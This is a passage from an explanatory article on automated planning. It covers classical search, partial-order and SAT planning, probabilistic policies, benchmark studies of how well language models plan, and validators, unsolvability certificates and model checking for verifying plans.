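In this set of facts, the report is in a folder that doesn't exist. The additive estimate for the set is only 2 because each fact is easy to achieve separately.

HSPr therefore looks in advance for pairs of facts that can never be true together. "Archive exists" and "archive is absent" are such a pair, because they are not both true at the start, and the only action that adds the first deletes the second. "Report is in archive" and "archive is absent" are another, because the only action that puts report in archive requires archive to exist, so, by the first pair, archive is not absent at that point. The planner discards any set of conditions that contains such a pair.

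HSPr generated sets of conditions six or seven times as fast as HSP2 generated states. This speed helped with deliveries and with the robot carrying balls, but it made no difference in many other domains, and in several HSPr did worse than HSP2.

### Leaving the order open

Forward and backward search both fix the order of the actions as they build a plan. But a hundred files can be moved in 100! different orders, all of which work. Partial-order planning searches through unfinished plans instead of states, and orders two actions only when there is a reason to.

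The planner starts with two artificial steps. "Start" has the initial facts as its effects, and "finish" has the goals as its preconditions. The planner then repeatedly picks a precondition that nothing supports yet, and finds an action to supply it, either a new one or one already in the plan. It records the decision as a causal link, such as

make-folder(archive) —[archive is unlocked]→ move(report, work, archive)

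Make-folder supplies the fact "archive is unlocked", which the move needs, so the fact must stay true until the move. A third action threatens this link if it deletes the fact and the ordering so far allows it to come between the two actions.

In the task where the user wants archive locked at the end, the planner adds lock(archive) to achieve that goal. This action undoes an effect of make-folder, because it makes "archive is unlocked" false. If it came between make-folder and the move, the move would be impossible, so it threatens the link. There are two ways to remove the threat by ordering:

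- **Demotion** puts the threatening action before the supplier. Here lock would come before make-folder, but lock needs archive to exist, and only make-folder can create it. The orderings would contradict each other.
- **Promotion** puts the threatening action after the consumer. Here lock comes after the move, which causes no contradiction.

By the same reasoning, the planner puts lock after the move of notes. In the finished plan, make-folder comes first, lock comes last, and the two moves can come in either order. The four actions can be arranged in 24 ways, and the plan allows only the two that work. *Resolving Threats to Unsafe Links*, a web page on a planner of this type, lists another method, called separation. If an action still contains a variable, as lock(d) does, the planner can require d to be a folder other than archive.

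McAllester and Rosenblatt's *Systematic Nonlinear Planning* gave a simple algorithm based on this approach. The algorithm is sound, so every plan it returns works, and complete, so it can find a plan whenever one exists. It is also systematic, so it never examines the same unfinished plan twice. The main disadvantage of partial-order planning is that an unfinished plan has no definite current state, which makes estimates like the length of a relaxed plan harder to apply. Causal links are still useful after the search, because they record why each action is in the plan and which facts must stay true until a later action uses them.

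### Planning as satisfiability

In 1992, Henry Kautz and Bart Selman proposed turning planning into a propositional satisfiability (SAT) problem. A SAT solver takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and looks for values that make the formula true. The planner first fixes the number of time steps, then creates one variable for each fluent at each moment and one for each action at each step. A two-step plan for the two files has three moments, so it needs 6 × 3 variables for fluents and 6 × 2 for actions, or 30 in total.

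The formula states that

- the initial state holds at time 0 and the goal holds at the end;
- if an action occurs at time t, its preconditions hold at t and its effects at t + 1;
- actions that interfere with each other do not occur at the same time;
- fluents do not change without a reason.

The last part is the frame problem again. In lecture slides on the method, Weld lists both the classical frame axioms and explanatory ones, which state that if a fluent changed, some action that changes it must have occurred:

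p(t) ∧ ¬p(t+1) → a₁(t) ∨ a₂(t) ∨ … ∨ aₖ(t)

where a₁ to aₖ are all the actions that make p false. A second axiom covers changes from false to true. For notes, the first axiom is

NotesInWork(t) ∧ ¬NotesInWork(t+1) → MoveNotesWorkArchive(t)

Explanatory axioms write out the idea behind successor state axioms for each time step. The two-file task has six fluents, so it needs 12 explanatory axioms per time step, compared with 52 classical ones.

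Explanatory axioms also allow several actions in the same step, provided they don't interfere, so two steps are enough for the two files. The solver can derive the plan without guessing. Archive doesn't exist at time 0, so neither file can move there in the first step. Both files must be in archive at time 2, so both must move in the second step. The moves require archive to exist at time 1, and since it doesn't exist at time 0, make-folder must occur in the first step.

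A planner normally doesn't know how many steps it needs, so it tries one, then two, and so on until the formula has a solution. The resulting plan has the fewest time steps, though not necessarily the fewest actions. If the task has no plan, the formulas keep getting longer. The planner could in theory stop after 2ⁿ − 1 steps, but in any large task it would run out of time or memory long before that.

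Kautz, in *Deconstructing Planning as Satisfiability*, recalls that the method was originally meant to generate interesting test problems for SAT solvers. By 1996, better solvers and better formulas had made it competitive with other planners. A few years later, heuristic search seemed so far ahead that many researchers dismissed the earlier success as a fluke, until the satisfiability planner Satplan took first place for optimal planning at the 2004 competition. The approach is attractive partly because a planner benefits from every improvement in general SAT solvers. *Planning as Satisfiability*, an undated web page about later work, states that the newest of these planners match and often outperform others while using almost no planning-specific techniques.

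### Plans that depend on what the agent finds

All of these methods assume that the agent knows the initial state. Suppose it doesn't know whether archive already exists. No fixed sequence of the available actions works in both cases, since make-folder is applicable only if archive is absent, while the moves need it to be present. A conditional plan includes an action that gathers the missing information, and continues according to the result:

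1. Check whether archive exists.
2. If it does not, make-folder(archive).
3. move(report, work, archive)
4. move(notes, work, archive)

The planner represents the agent's knowledge by a belief state, the set of states the world could be in. Here the set initially has two members. An ordinary action changes each member by progression, and can be applied only if its preconditions hold in all of them. A sensing action divides the set according to the possible results, and the planner must find the rest of the plan for each part.

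A conditional plan reaches the goal if every branch ends with the goal true in every state that is still possible. This definition doesn't depend on how likely each branch is, so the plan must reach the goal in unlikely cases as well as common ones.

That is demanding because the planner now searches through sets of states. Six fluents allow 64 states but about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ non-empty sets of those states. The plan may also grow, since ten independent yes-or-no questions can lead to 1,024 branches. The plan in the example stays short because both branches lead to the same state after step 2.

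Partial-order planners can also produce conditional plans. To do so, the planner must record the contingencies (combinations of sensing results) in which each action and causal link matters. *Resolving Threats to Unsafe Links* describes another way to handle a threat in such plans, which is to ensure that the harmful effect doesn't occur in the contingency where the link is needed.

Sometimes a different action makes sensing unnecessary. For example, a Unix command can create a folder if it is missing and otherwise do nothing. A fixed plan that starts with this command works whether or not the folder already exists.

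### Policies and probabilities

Suppose again that each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise changes nothing, and that the agent can see the result. The agent can then follow this policy: if archive is absent, create it; if report is in work, move report; otherwise, if notes is in work, move notes.

There are several things one could mean by saying that this policy reaches the goal.

| Requirement | Does the policy meet it? |
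|---|---|
| It reaches the goal within a fixed number of steps, whatever happens | No, because a move could fail any number of times |
| The goal stays reachable from every state that can occur under the policy | Yes, because the agent can always try again |
| It reaches the goal with at least a given probability | Yes, for any probability up to 1 if there is no limit on attempts |

A planner needs only the possible outcomes of each action to use the first two requirements, but it also needs their probabilities to use the third. Without retries, both moves succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. This rises to 97.2% if the agent can make three attempts in total across the two moves, 99.6% with four, and 100% with no limit. With no limit, the agent needs 3.2 actions on average, including creating the folder.

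To find the best policy, a planner can compute the highest achievable probability of success, V(s), for every state. It is 1 in a goal state, and elsewhere

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

where the sum is over the possible next states s′. The planner starts with 0 for all states outside the goal and applies the equation repeatedly. After k rounds, V(s) is the best probability of reaching the goal within k actions. For a single file that is still in work, with archive in place, the values are 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on. The policy then chooses an action that achieves the maximum, with one precaution: if several do, it must choose one that makes progress, because an action that changes nothing can have the same value as one that leads to the goal.

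When an action can have outcomes that the agent can't undo, there may be no policy that keeps the goal reachable in every case. Suppose that each attempt to archive a file has a 90% chance of succeeding, a 9% chance of changing nothing and a 1% chance of destroying the file. Even if the agent can retry without limit, the probability v of archiving one file satisfies v = 0.9 + 0.09v, which gives about 98.9%, or 97.8% for both files. Whether 97.8% is acceptable depends on what the files are worth, which the requirement has to specify.

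The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent. If a move failed because the network is down, the next one will probably fail too, and a policy that depends only on where the files are will keep trying. The modeller can add the state of the network as a fluent. If the agent can't observe it directly, the policy has to depend on how probable each state is given everything the agent has seen, so a series of failures can lead the agent to stop trying and do something else.

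## How well language models plan

A language model can write out a plan directly, without a search. The user puts the initial state, the goal and the action descriptions in a prompt, and the model replies with a list of actions. This procedure doesn't guarantee that the plan is valid, or that the model finds a plan whenever one exists. Researchers therefore measure how often it works by checking each plan with a validator.

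### PlanBench and disguised names

Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues built *PlanBench* (2022), a set of tests of planning and reasoning about change. They first tested GPT-4 and InstructGPT-3 in the block-stacking domain Blocksworld, and concluded that such models were "pretty ineffective" at the task.

The group kept testing new models on 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks and plans of 2 to 16 steps. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that, as of September 2024, the best ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the tasks, and GPT-4o solved 35.5%.

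The researchers also disguised the same 600 tasks by replacing the names of the actions and facts, and called the result Mystery Blocksworld. Disguised with random strings, the move action for the two files could look like this:

```
(:action xq4
  :parameters   (?a - t9 ?b ?c - m2)
  :precondition (and (r7 ?a ?b)
                     (k1 ?c)
                     (not (= ?b ?c)))
  :effect       (and (r7 ?a ?c)
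                     (not (r7 ?a ?b))))
```

A classical planner finds the same plan when the names in a task are changed, because it doesn't use their meanings. But every ordinary language model solved less than 5% of the renamed tasks, and most solved none unless the prompt included an example. Telling GPT-4 what each new name stood for raised its score only to 10%.

Valmeekam and colleagues took this as evidence that language models plan by "approximate retrieval", producing text that resembles plans in their training data, and that retrieval alone cannot solve planning in general. They recommended using a language model to translate a task into a form a classical planner can use, or pairing the model with a program that checks its plans.

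OpenAI's o1-preview, which generates a long chain of reasoning before it answers, did much better. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary tasks, 52.8% of the Mystery tasks and 37.3% of a new version with random names. On 110 larger tasks with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest plans have at least 20 steps, it solved only 23.6%. It also cost about $42 per hundred tasks, while the classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 tasks in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer.

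### Frontier models against classical planners

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which Corrêa and colleagues first released in November 2025 and revised in 2026, reaches a different conclusion. They took eight domains from the 2023 planning competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, to reduce the risk that a model had seen them in training. Some are very large, such as Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps.

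Each language model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools. A plan counted only if the validator VAL accepted it. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 45. For the language models, the number after the arrow is the result with all names replaced by random strings.

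| Domain | LAMA | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 29 | 21 → 12 | 34 → 31 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 18 | 23 | 38 → 33 | 44 → 40 |
| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 10 | 21 | 10 → 3 | 25 → 18 |
| Miconic (operating a lift) | 45 | 45 | 35 → 28 | 36 → 35 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 34 | 31 | 14 → 10 | 16 → 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 21 | 22 | 15 → 7 | 15 → 14 |
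| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 15 | 30 | 45 → 38 | 45 → 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 33 | 27 → 21 | 30 → 34 |
| **Total of 360** | **204** | **234** | **205 → 152** | **245 → 231** |

Gemini solved 11 more tasks overall than Scorpion Maidu, the strongest classical planner in the test. It solved a total of 45 more in four of the domains and 34 fewer in the other four. Corrêa and colleagues observe that language models do especially well where the same pattern of actions repeats, as in Childsnack and Spanner. In Rovers, Gemini solved fewer than half as many tasks as LAMA, another classical planner.

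A difference of a few tasks may also be due to chance, because each model tried each task only once. For example, Gemini solved four more Transport tasks with disguised names than with the real ones, although the disguise only removes information. It is safer to conclude that Gemini and the best classical planners are about level on these tasks than that Gemini is ahead.

Language models have clearly improved at planning since 2024, though. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks, and GPT-4.1 solved 20 with real names and none with disguised ones. Several of the newer models' valid plans have more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced a valid 1,729-step plan for a lift. Stronger models have come out since, so these totals probably understate what language models can now do.

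The comparison measures how many tasks each system solved, not how much computing power it used. The classical planners ran on a single processor core and often needed only seconds. DeepSeek-R1, an open model that solved 157 tasks, needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory to run. The study also accepted any valid plan, however long. Classical planners remain far ahead at finding plans guaranteed to be the shortest.

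### Familiar domains behind unfamiliar names

Random names hide a domain less well from a newer model. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often identified the domain from the structure of the actions, for example by noticing that something pushes boxes around a grid. It consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never the other four domains. In the domains it recognised, it may have used solution methods from its training data.

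Disguising the tasks reduced the number Gemini solved by seven in the four domains it recognised, from 104 to 97, and by seven in the four it did not, from 141 to 134. If recognition explained Gemini's success, the loss should have been larger in the domains it did not recognise. Gemini did generate many more tokens of reasoning on the disguised tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536.

Some models still plan much worse when predicates are renamed. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed a growing share of the predicates in small Blocksworld tasks whose shortest plans had at most 12 steps. The proportion of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40% with every predicate renamed. The model they tested never declined to answer, but wrote more malformed or inapplicable actions.

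A model can also learn to plan in some domains without learning to plan in others. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) trained a small model (1.7 billion parameters) on 40,000 tasks and plans from ten competition domains. It solved 82.9% of new tasks from those domains but none of 500 tasks from two domains it had not trained on. Further training that rewarded the model whenever VAL accepted a plan did not help with the unfamiliar domains.

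This result cannot be applied directly to Gemini, which solved tasks in eight domains without special training on any of them. But all eight domains are public, so although the tasks were new and Gemini could not have memorised plans for them, it may have practised on other tasks from the same domains during training.

### Following steps and ruling things out

Writing a valid plan takes several skills, and a single success rate does not separate them. ACPBench Hard, a benchmark by Harsha Kokel and colleagues, tests these skills separately, using 1,040 questions of eight kinds about tasks in 13 planning domains. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (July 2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues used it to test 11 open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

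They borrowed a statistical method from educational testing. The method gives each model i one or more abilities θ and each question j a matching number of difficulties b, and estimates them from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The version that fitted best, allowing for its complexity, has two abilities:

P(correct) = σ(θᵢ₁ − bⱼ₁) · σ(θᵢ₂ − bⱼ₂)

where σ converts any number into a probability. The two probabilities are multiplied, so strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 90% chance on one and a 20% chance on the other answers correctly only 18% of the time.

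The researchers interpret one of the two abilities as tracking single steps, which includes working out the next state and checking a plan, and the other as judging what can be reached at all, which includes finding landmarks. Larger models and longer reasoning improved how well the models tracked steps but hardly changed how well they judged what can be reached.

The models were also given files for recording visited states and dead ends, but seven of the eight that could use the files did no better overall than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

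The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3.5 27B under three conditions. In the middle column, the prompt included a correct and complete list of the relevant possibilities. In the last column, the model wrote its own program to list them.

| Question | Reasoning only | Enumeration supplied | Own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a plan | 93.1% | 94.6% | 55.4% |
| Working out the next state | 76.2% | 74.6% | 13.1% |
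| Listing the applicable actions | 39.2% | 43.8% | 27.7% |
| Which facts are reachable | 56.9% | 70.0% | 35.4% |
| Finding landmarks | 53.8% | 52.3% | 22.3% |
| Which actions are reachable | 6.9% | 10.0% | 7.7% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the model can use a list of the possibilities but cannot produce one. The results on questions about reachable facts support this well, but supplying the list made little difference on the other two kinds of reachability question. The programs failed mostly because the model described the task wrongly in code. Every program that listed the possibilities correctly gave the right answer.

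Listing the applicable actions counts mainly as a step-tracking task, but Qwen did worse on it than on landmarks, which suggests that part of the difficulty is producing a complete list. Question format also matters. When asked about reachable actions, models that reasoned step by step averaged 63% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives about 50%, but less than 3% when they had to produce the answer themselves.

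These weaknesses are compatible with Gemini's success at writing plans. A planner can show that a goal is reachable by finding one sequence of actions that works, but to show that a goal is unreachable, it has to rule out every sequence. For instance, if archive has room for only one file, a list of failed plans, however long, doesn't prove that the two files can't both end up there.

The difference in models also matters. Huang and colleagues did not test the leading proprietary models, and they acknowledge that larger models may have reasoning abilities that the ones they tested lack.

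### Unsolvable tasks and acting step by step

Recognising that a task is unsolvable means ruling out every possible plan. Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 small Blocksworld tasks unsolvable by adding an impossible condition to each goal. The model o1-preview identified 27 of them as unsolvable, wrote a full plan for 54, and returned an empty plan for the other 19.

In October 2026, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues reported even lower figures for older models. They wrote 50 tasks in ordinary language, ten of them unsolvable. In one delivery domain, for example, they removed the only truck in the destination city. The models recognised an unsolvable task in 32 of 360 attempts, or 8.9%. When the models planned in advance, more than half of their successes came from a single task, in which a robot could not pick up any ball. They wrongly claimed that no plan existed in only one of 1,440 attempts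 at solvable tasks.

On the 40 solvable tasks, the researchers compared writing a complete plan in advance with acting one step at a time. The table shows each model's best result across all prompting methods and agent designs.

| Model | Planning in advance | Acting step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.0% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 12.5% |

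The figures are imprecise because there are so few tasks. The 95% interval for GPT-4o is 65% to 90% when it plans in advance and 25% to 55% when it acts.

Acting did not have to be harder, because an agent could use four queries to get the full description of the task, work out a complete plan internally and then carry it out. The researchers proved that such an agent succeeds at least as often as the planner it copies, provided the plan fits within the allowed number of calls, which every successful plan did. They suspect that the agents instead committed to one action at a time without a complete plan, and were too confident in their beliefs about the state.

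Success rates would probably be higher in a real file system, because it would usually return an error for an inapplicable action and let the agent try something else instead of ending the attempt.

More elaborate prompting did not reliably help. In the Tree of Thoughts method, the model proposes several ways to continue a plan, scores them and keeps the best. The method used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct request and lowered the success rate of three of the four models.

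The age of the models explains most of the apparent conflict with Corrêa and colleagues. GPT-4.1, which is newer than GPT-4o, did very badly in their test too. Task size should have made the October study easier, since its shortest plans have between 2 and 63 steps and most of its tasks are therefore much smaller than the largest ones Gemini faced. The low success rates therefore apply to an earlier generation of models and are weak evidence of how Gemini 3.1 Pro would do on the same tasks.

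The findings on acting and on unsolvable tasks are harder to dismiss. Corrêa and colleagues gave each model a complete formal description of the task and counted only the valid plans it wrote in advance. A high score on that test does not show that a model would recognise an impossible task or do as well when choosing actions one by one.

### Models that write heuristics

A language model can also help a classical planner without writing any plans. *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) describes a method in which the model writes a heuristic for a domain as a Python function, and an ordinary search algorithm uses it to find plans. The search still applies the formal action model at every step, so any plan it returns is valid according to that model, though a bad heuristic can make the search slower.

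The original method has the model write 25 heuristics per domain, tests them all on training tasks and keeps the one that solves the most. But the model can't tell from a poor score what to fix, so Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026), in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, test for a specific property. They call a heuristic "direct" if a planner that always moves to a state with a lower estimate can never get stuck before it reaches the goal. With a direct heuristic, a planner needs only hill climbing, which keeps no alternatives to return to.

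Suppose the model's first heuristic for the file task counts the files that are not yet in archive. The estimate for the initial state is 2. The only useful action, creating archive, leaves the estimate at 2, so hill climbing gets stuck. The checking program returns the initial state and its successors to the model as a counterexample. The model can then add 1 to the estimate whenever archive is missing, which makes the estimates along the plan 3, 2, 1 and 0.

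In one Blocksworld problem, two blocks were each in the way of the other. The first heuristic did not account for this until the robot picked one up, so the estimate rose from 4 to 5 just as the robot made progress. The repaired version accounted for the deadlock from the start, so the estimate began at 6 and fell to 5 when the robot picked up a block.

Pereira and colleagues tested the method with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 900 tasks in ten domains, allowing five minutes per task. Hill climbing with the repaired heuristics solved 623 tasks on average. With the best-of-25 method, hill climbing solved 430 tasks, and a search that can return to earlier states solved 573. With the FF planner's relaxed-plan estimate, hill climbing solved 30 tasks and the other search solved 298.

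The 298 figure is a weak standard for classical planning because all these searches ran in a planner written in Python. But the two ways of generating heuristics can be compared fairly, since both used the same language model and planner. The repair method also needed an average of only 3.4 heuristics per domain instead of 25.

The checks did not prove that the property holds throughout a domain, because they covered only small training tasks and the program accepted a heuristic if it found no counterexample within 30 seconds per task. Even so, hill climbing got stuck only once in 2,700 attempts at the larger test tasks, and all the other failures were timeouts.

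In the eight domains that both studies used, the repaired heuristics solved about 69% of the tasks, and Gemini solved 68% when it wrote the plans itself. This comparison is rough because the tasks were different, though they came from the same size ranges. The heuristics did better for lifts, where they solved every task, while Gemini's own plans did better for spanners and sandwiches. Gemini's planning took a separate model call for each task, whereas a finished heuristic needs no further calls.

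In *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) see a wider move towards using language models to build planners that rarely call a model when they run. For instance, a model could write a complete program that creates the archive folder and moves every file into it. Such a program needs no search, but unlike a heuristic, it can produce an invalid plan if it contains a mistake.

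## Checking a whole plan before it runs

A classical planner returns only plans that are valid in its action model, unless the program has a bug. Plans written by language models or people may not be valid. A validator can check a plan from any source, using only the action model, the initial state, the goal and the plan.

### The validator's algorithm

The algorithm is progression with tests added:

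1. Start with the initial state.
2. Take the next action in the plan. Check that the action model contains it and that its arguments have the right types.
3. Test each precondition in the current state. If one is false, stop and report the action.
4. Remove the facts that the action deletes, then insert the ones it adds.
5. Return to step 2 until no actions are left.
6. Test the goal in the last state, and accept the plan if the goal is true.

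Suppose a language model forgets to create the folder and proposes only the two moves, report first. The validator starts with the state {work exists, report in work, notes in work}. Two preconditions of the first move are true, because report is in work, and work and archive are different folders. The third is false, because "archive exists" is not in the state. The error report could look like this:

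```
Step 1: (move report work archive)
Precondition not satisfied: (present archive)
Advice: make (present archive) true before step 1
```

The advice specifies which condition is unmet but not which action would make it true. If the precondition joins several facts with "and", the advice lists all the false ones. If it joins them with "or", making one of them true is enough. Choosing the actions for a repair can be as hard as planning, but often only one action could make the missing fact true, as with make-folder here.

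Checking a plan takes much less computation than finding one. Checking the complete three-step plan takes seven precondition tests, five changes to the state and two goal tests. For a hundred files, checking takes 301 precondition tests, 201 changes and 100 goal tests. The time grows linearly with the length of the plan if the size of each action is limited, whereas finding a plan is PSPACE-complete. For some tasks, every plan is exponentially long, so checking one also takes exponential time.

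### VAL

In *VAL*, Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe the best-known validator for PDDL, which they built for the 2002 planning competition. It checked several thousand plans there, and it also gave planner developers a common interpretation of the language. This helps because a proof that a planner is sound depends on how its developer reads the definition of PDDL, and two developers may read it differently.

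VAL can also check plans in which quantities change continuously. Howey and colleagues used it in planning operations for Beagle 2, a Mars lander, whose battery charge had to stay above a minimum while solar panels charged it and instruments drained it. Testing such a condition only at the start and end of an activity can miss a violation. One of their examples is the condition

t⁴ − 3t + 1 > 0 for t between 0 and 3

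The expression is 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but −1 at t = 1. VAL therefore looks for the points where the expression crosses zero. The versions of VAL on King's College London's page *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'* extend the checks to later forms of PDDL.

### Validators with a proof of correctness

Validators can have bugs too. *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2018) reports bugs in VAL and in INVAL, a slower validator written to follow the definition of PDDL more closely. VAL could confuse two facts if their names looked the same when run together, so it could accept an invalid plan. In the file example, it could treat "notes is in old" as proof that a file called "note" is in a folder called "sold". VAL also crashed on 111 problems from past competitions, and INVAL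 never finished on some problems with circular type definitions.

Abdulaziz and Lammich wrote a validator in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. They defined a valid plan in about 50 lines, compared with 224 lines of code for the same part of VAL. They then wrote a faster program and proved that it accepts a plan exactly when the problem is well formed and the plan is valid under the definition. Its speed was comparable to VAL's. In most competition domains, it checked every plan within a twentieth of a second, and the slowest plan overall took about five seconds.

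A user still has to trust the definition, Isabelle itself, and the parser that reads the PDDL files, which the proof does not cover. The proved part handles most classical competition problems but not durations. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) extends the approach to durations. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) provides a similar guarantee in Lean, another proof checker, for general plans that language models write. It translates a PDDL problem into Lean and proves that any plan the Lean function accepts solves the original problem.

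### Proving that no plan exists

A validator can't check a claim that a task is unsolvable, because there is no plan to run. The claim may come from a bug in the planner or a guess. The first planning competition for unsolvable tasks discouraged guessing by disqualifying a planner from a whole domain if it wrongly called one task unsolvable.

Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, proposed that planners output a certificate, which is a description of a set of states that meets three conditions:

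- The set contains the initial state.
- It contains no goal state.
- No action leads from a state in the set to a state outside it.

Any plan starts inside the set and can never leave it, so it can never reach the goal. Every unsolvable task has such a set, because the set of all states reachable from the start meets the conditions.

Suppose archive has room for only one file. One certificate that works is the set of all states in which archive holds at most one file and, if it holds one, exists and is full. Creating archive, moving a file in and moving it out again all keep the state within this set. The set excludes the goal, so no plan of any length can put both files in archive. Requiring only that archive hold at most one file would fail the third condition, because the set would then include impossible states in which archive holds report but still has room, and moving notes there would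 leave the set.

The certificate is useful only if a program can check it without listing every state. Eriksson and colleagues proved that the check takes polynomial time in the size of the certificate if the planner writes the set in one of several restricted logical forms. One form allows only statements about one or two facts, such as "report is not in archive or archive is full". Five such statements are enough to describe the set for the two files.

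Their shorter paper, *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning*, reports tests of the method with two heuristics in the planner Fast Downward, modified to produce certificates. With the maximum estimate, the unmodified planner found 212 tasks unsolvable. The modified version produced certificates for 136 of them within 30 minutes each, and the checker confirmed 123 within four hours each. With a heuristic based on simplified versions of the task, the unmodified planner found 223 tasks unsolvable, the modified version produced 191 certificates, and the checker confirmed 155. The checker found no false certificates, but it ran out of time or memory on the ones it did not confirm.

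Some of this overhead is unavoidable because certificates can be exponentially long in the worst case unless NP and PSPACE, two complexity classes that most researchers consider different, are equal, as Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) note in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*. In their method for tasks with durations, a fast, unverified program does the search and a formally verified checker confirms its certificate. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) takes a similar approach to claims that a plan has the lowest possible cost, using a general-purpose proof checker.

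### Rules about what happens along the way

The basic validator tests the goal only in the last state, so it accepts a plan that does something harmful on the way. Suppose work and archive are on different disks, and the agent has to read a file into memory, write it to the new folder and delete the original. After reading the file, it can do the other two steps in either order.

| After this many steps | Folders holding report if the agent deletes first | Folders holding report if it writes first |
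|---|---|---|
| 1 (read) | work | work |
| 2 | none | work and archive |
| 3 | archive | archive |

Both orders end in the same state. But if the agent crashes after the second step, the first order loses report.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express rules about a whole sequence of states. Its main operators are G, for "in every state from now on"; F, for "in some state from now on"; X, for "in the next state"; and U, for "until". The rule that no file is ever without a copy is

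G [(report in work ∨ report in archive) ∧ (notes in work ∨ notes in archive)]

A validator can check this rule for a fixed plan with predictable actions by testing the part in square brackets in every state. It rejects the plan that deletes first.

PDDL 3 has a similar notation. The following version covers any number of files and folders:

```
(:constraints
  (always (forall (?f - file)
    (exists (?d - folder) (in ?f ?d)))))
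```

Rules like this can make planning considerably harder. *LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an agent has to reach a red ball. The shortest plan has four actions, but it has 14 if the agent must never unlock the green door, must visit a certain room, and must later have a purple box in another room. All the language models tested, including GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3, did worse as the number of constraints grew. In this example, o3 tried to pick up the box without facing it, and DeepSeek-R1 ignored the rule about where the box had to go. The researchers translated each constrained task into an ordinary one so that a standard validator could check the plans automatically.

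### Model checking

Writing before deleting is safe only if the write succeeds. If the disk is full, the write may fail, and the agent then deletes the only copy. Checking only the sequence of states in which every action works as intended doesn't reveal this danger.

Model checking tests a rule on every possible sequence. The checking program takes a description of the possible states, the initial states, the transitions between them and the facts true in each state. If a sequence breaks the rule, the program returns it as a counterexample. Here, the agent reads the report, fails to write it and then deletes it. The modeller could then add a precondition that the agent may delete a file only if another folder also holds it. The plan would then stop after the failed write and miss its goal, but the file would be kept.

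Bounded model checking uses a SAT solver to search for counterexamples of a fixed length k. The formula requires that the first state be an initial state, that each later state follow from the one before it, and that the sequence break the rule. This is the same method as planning as satisfiability, except that the formula requires a violation instead of the goal. If the formula has no solution, no counterexample of length k exists.

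When outcomes have known probabilities, a probabilistic model checker can compute how likely a policy is to break a rule. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) uses one to check policies written by language models. In the main example, an agent on a grid has to visit three places in order while avoiding a moving obstacle. Each move succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise slips to one side. The agent must reach each place with probability at least 0.8 and avoid the obstacle on each leg with probability at least 0.7.

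The language model writes a short list of general rules, such as "move closer to the next place if the move cannot slip into the obstacle's path". The checker computes the worst case over all the choices the rules allow. If a requirement fails, the language model gets a description of the states where things go wrong and revises its rules. In one case, the checker rejected a list because the probability of visiting two places in the right order was 0.793, just below the required 0.8, and a new list achieved 0.822.

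The rule lists met all requirements on about 90% of new grids, compared with at most 77% for the other methods tested. On the remaining grids, the rules failed the check, so the system did not use them. Checking an existing list was 15 to 103 times as fast as computing a policy for a new grid from scratch.

### Language models that write the formal model

Arya and colleagues gave the checker a correct description of the grid. For many tasks nobody has written such a description, so Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues had language models write one in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (October 2025). Each model received a task and a plan in ordinary language, based on PlanBench, and translated them into a set of states and transitions and an LTL rule. The model checker NuSMV then determined whether the plan obeyed the rule. For comparison, the researchers also asked the same language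 models directly whether each plan was valid.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal translation: no usable result | 34.6% | 6.9% |
| Formal translation: accuracy on the rest | 52.1% | 95.9% |
| Direct judgment: accuracy on all plans | 80.4% | 99.6% |

Both models did better when they judged plans directly than when they translated them for a model checker. GPT-5 got 99.6% right by judging directly and about 89% by translating, if plans with no usable result count as failures. Translating also took three times as long. Some of GPT-5's translations passed the model checker although they did not fully match the plan.

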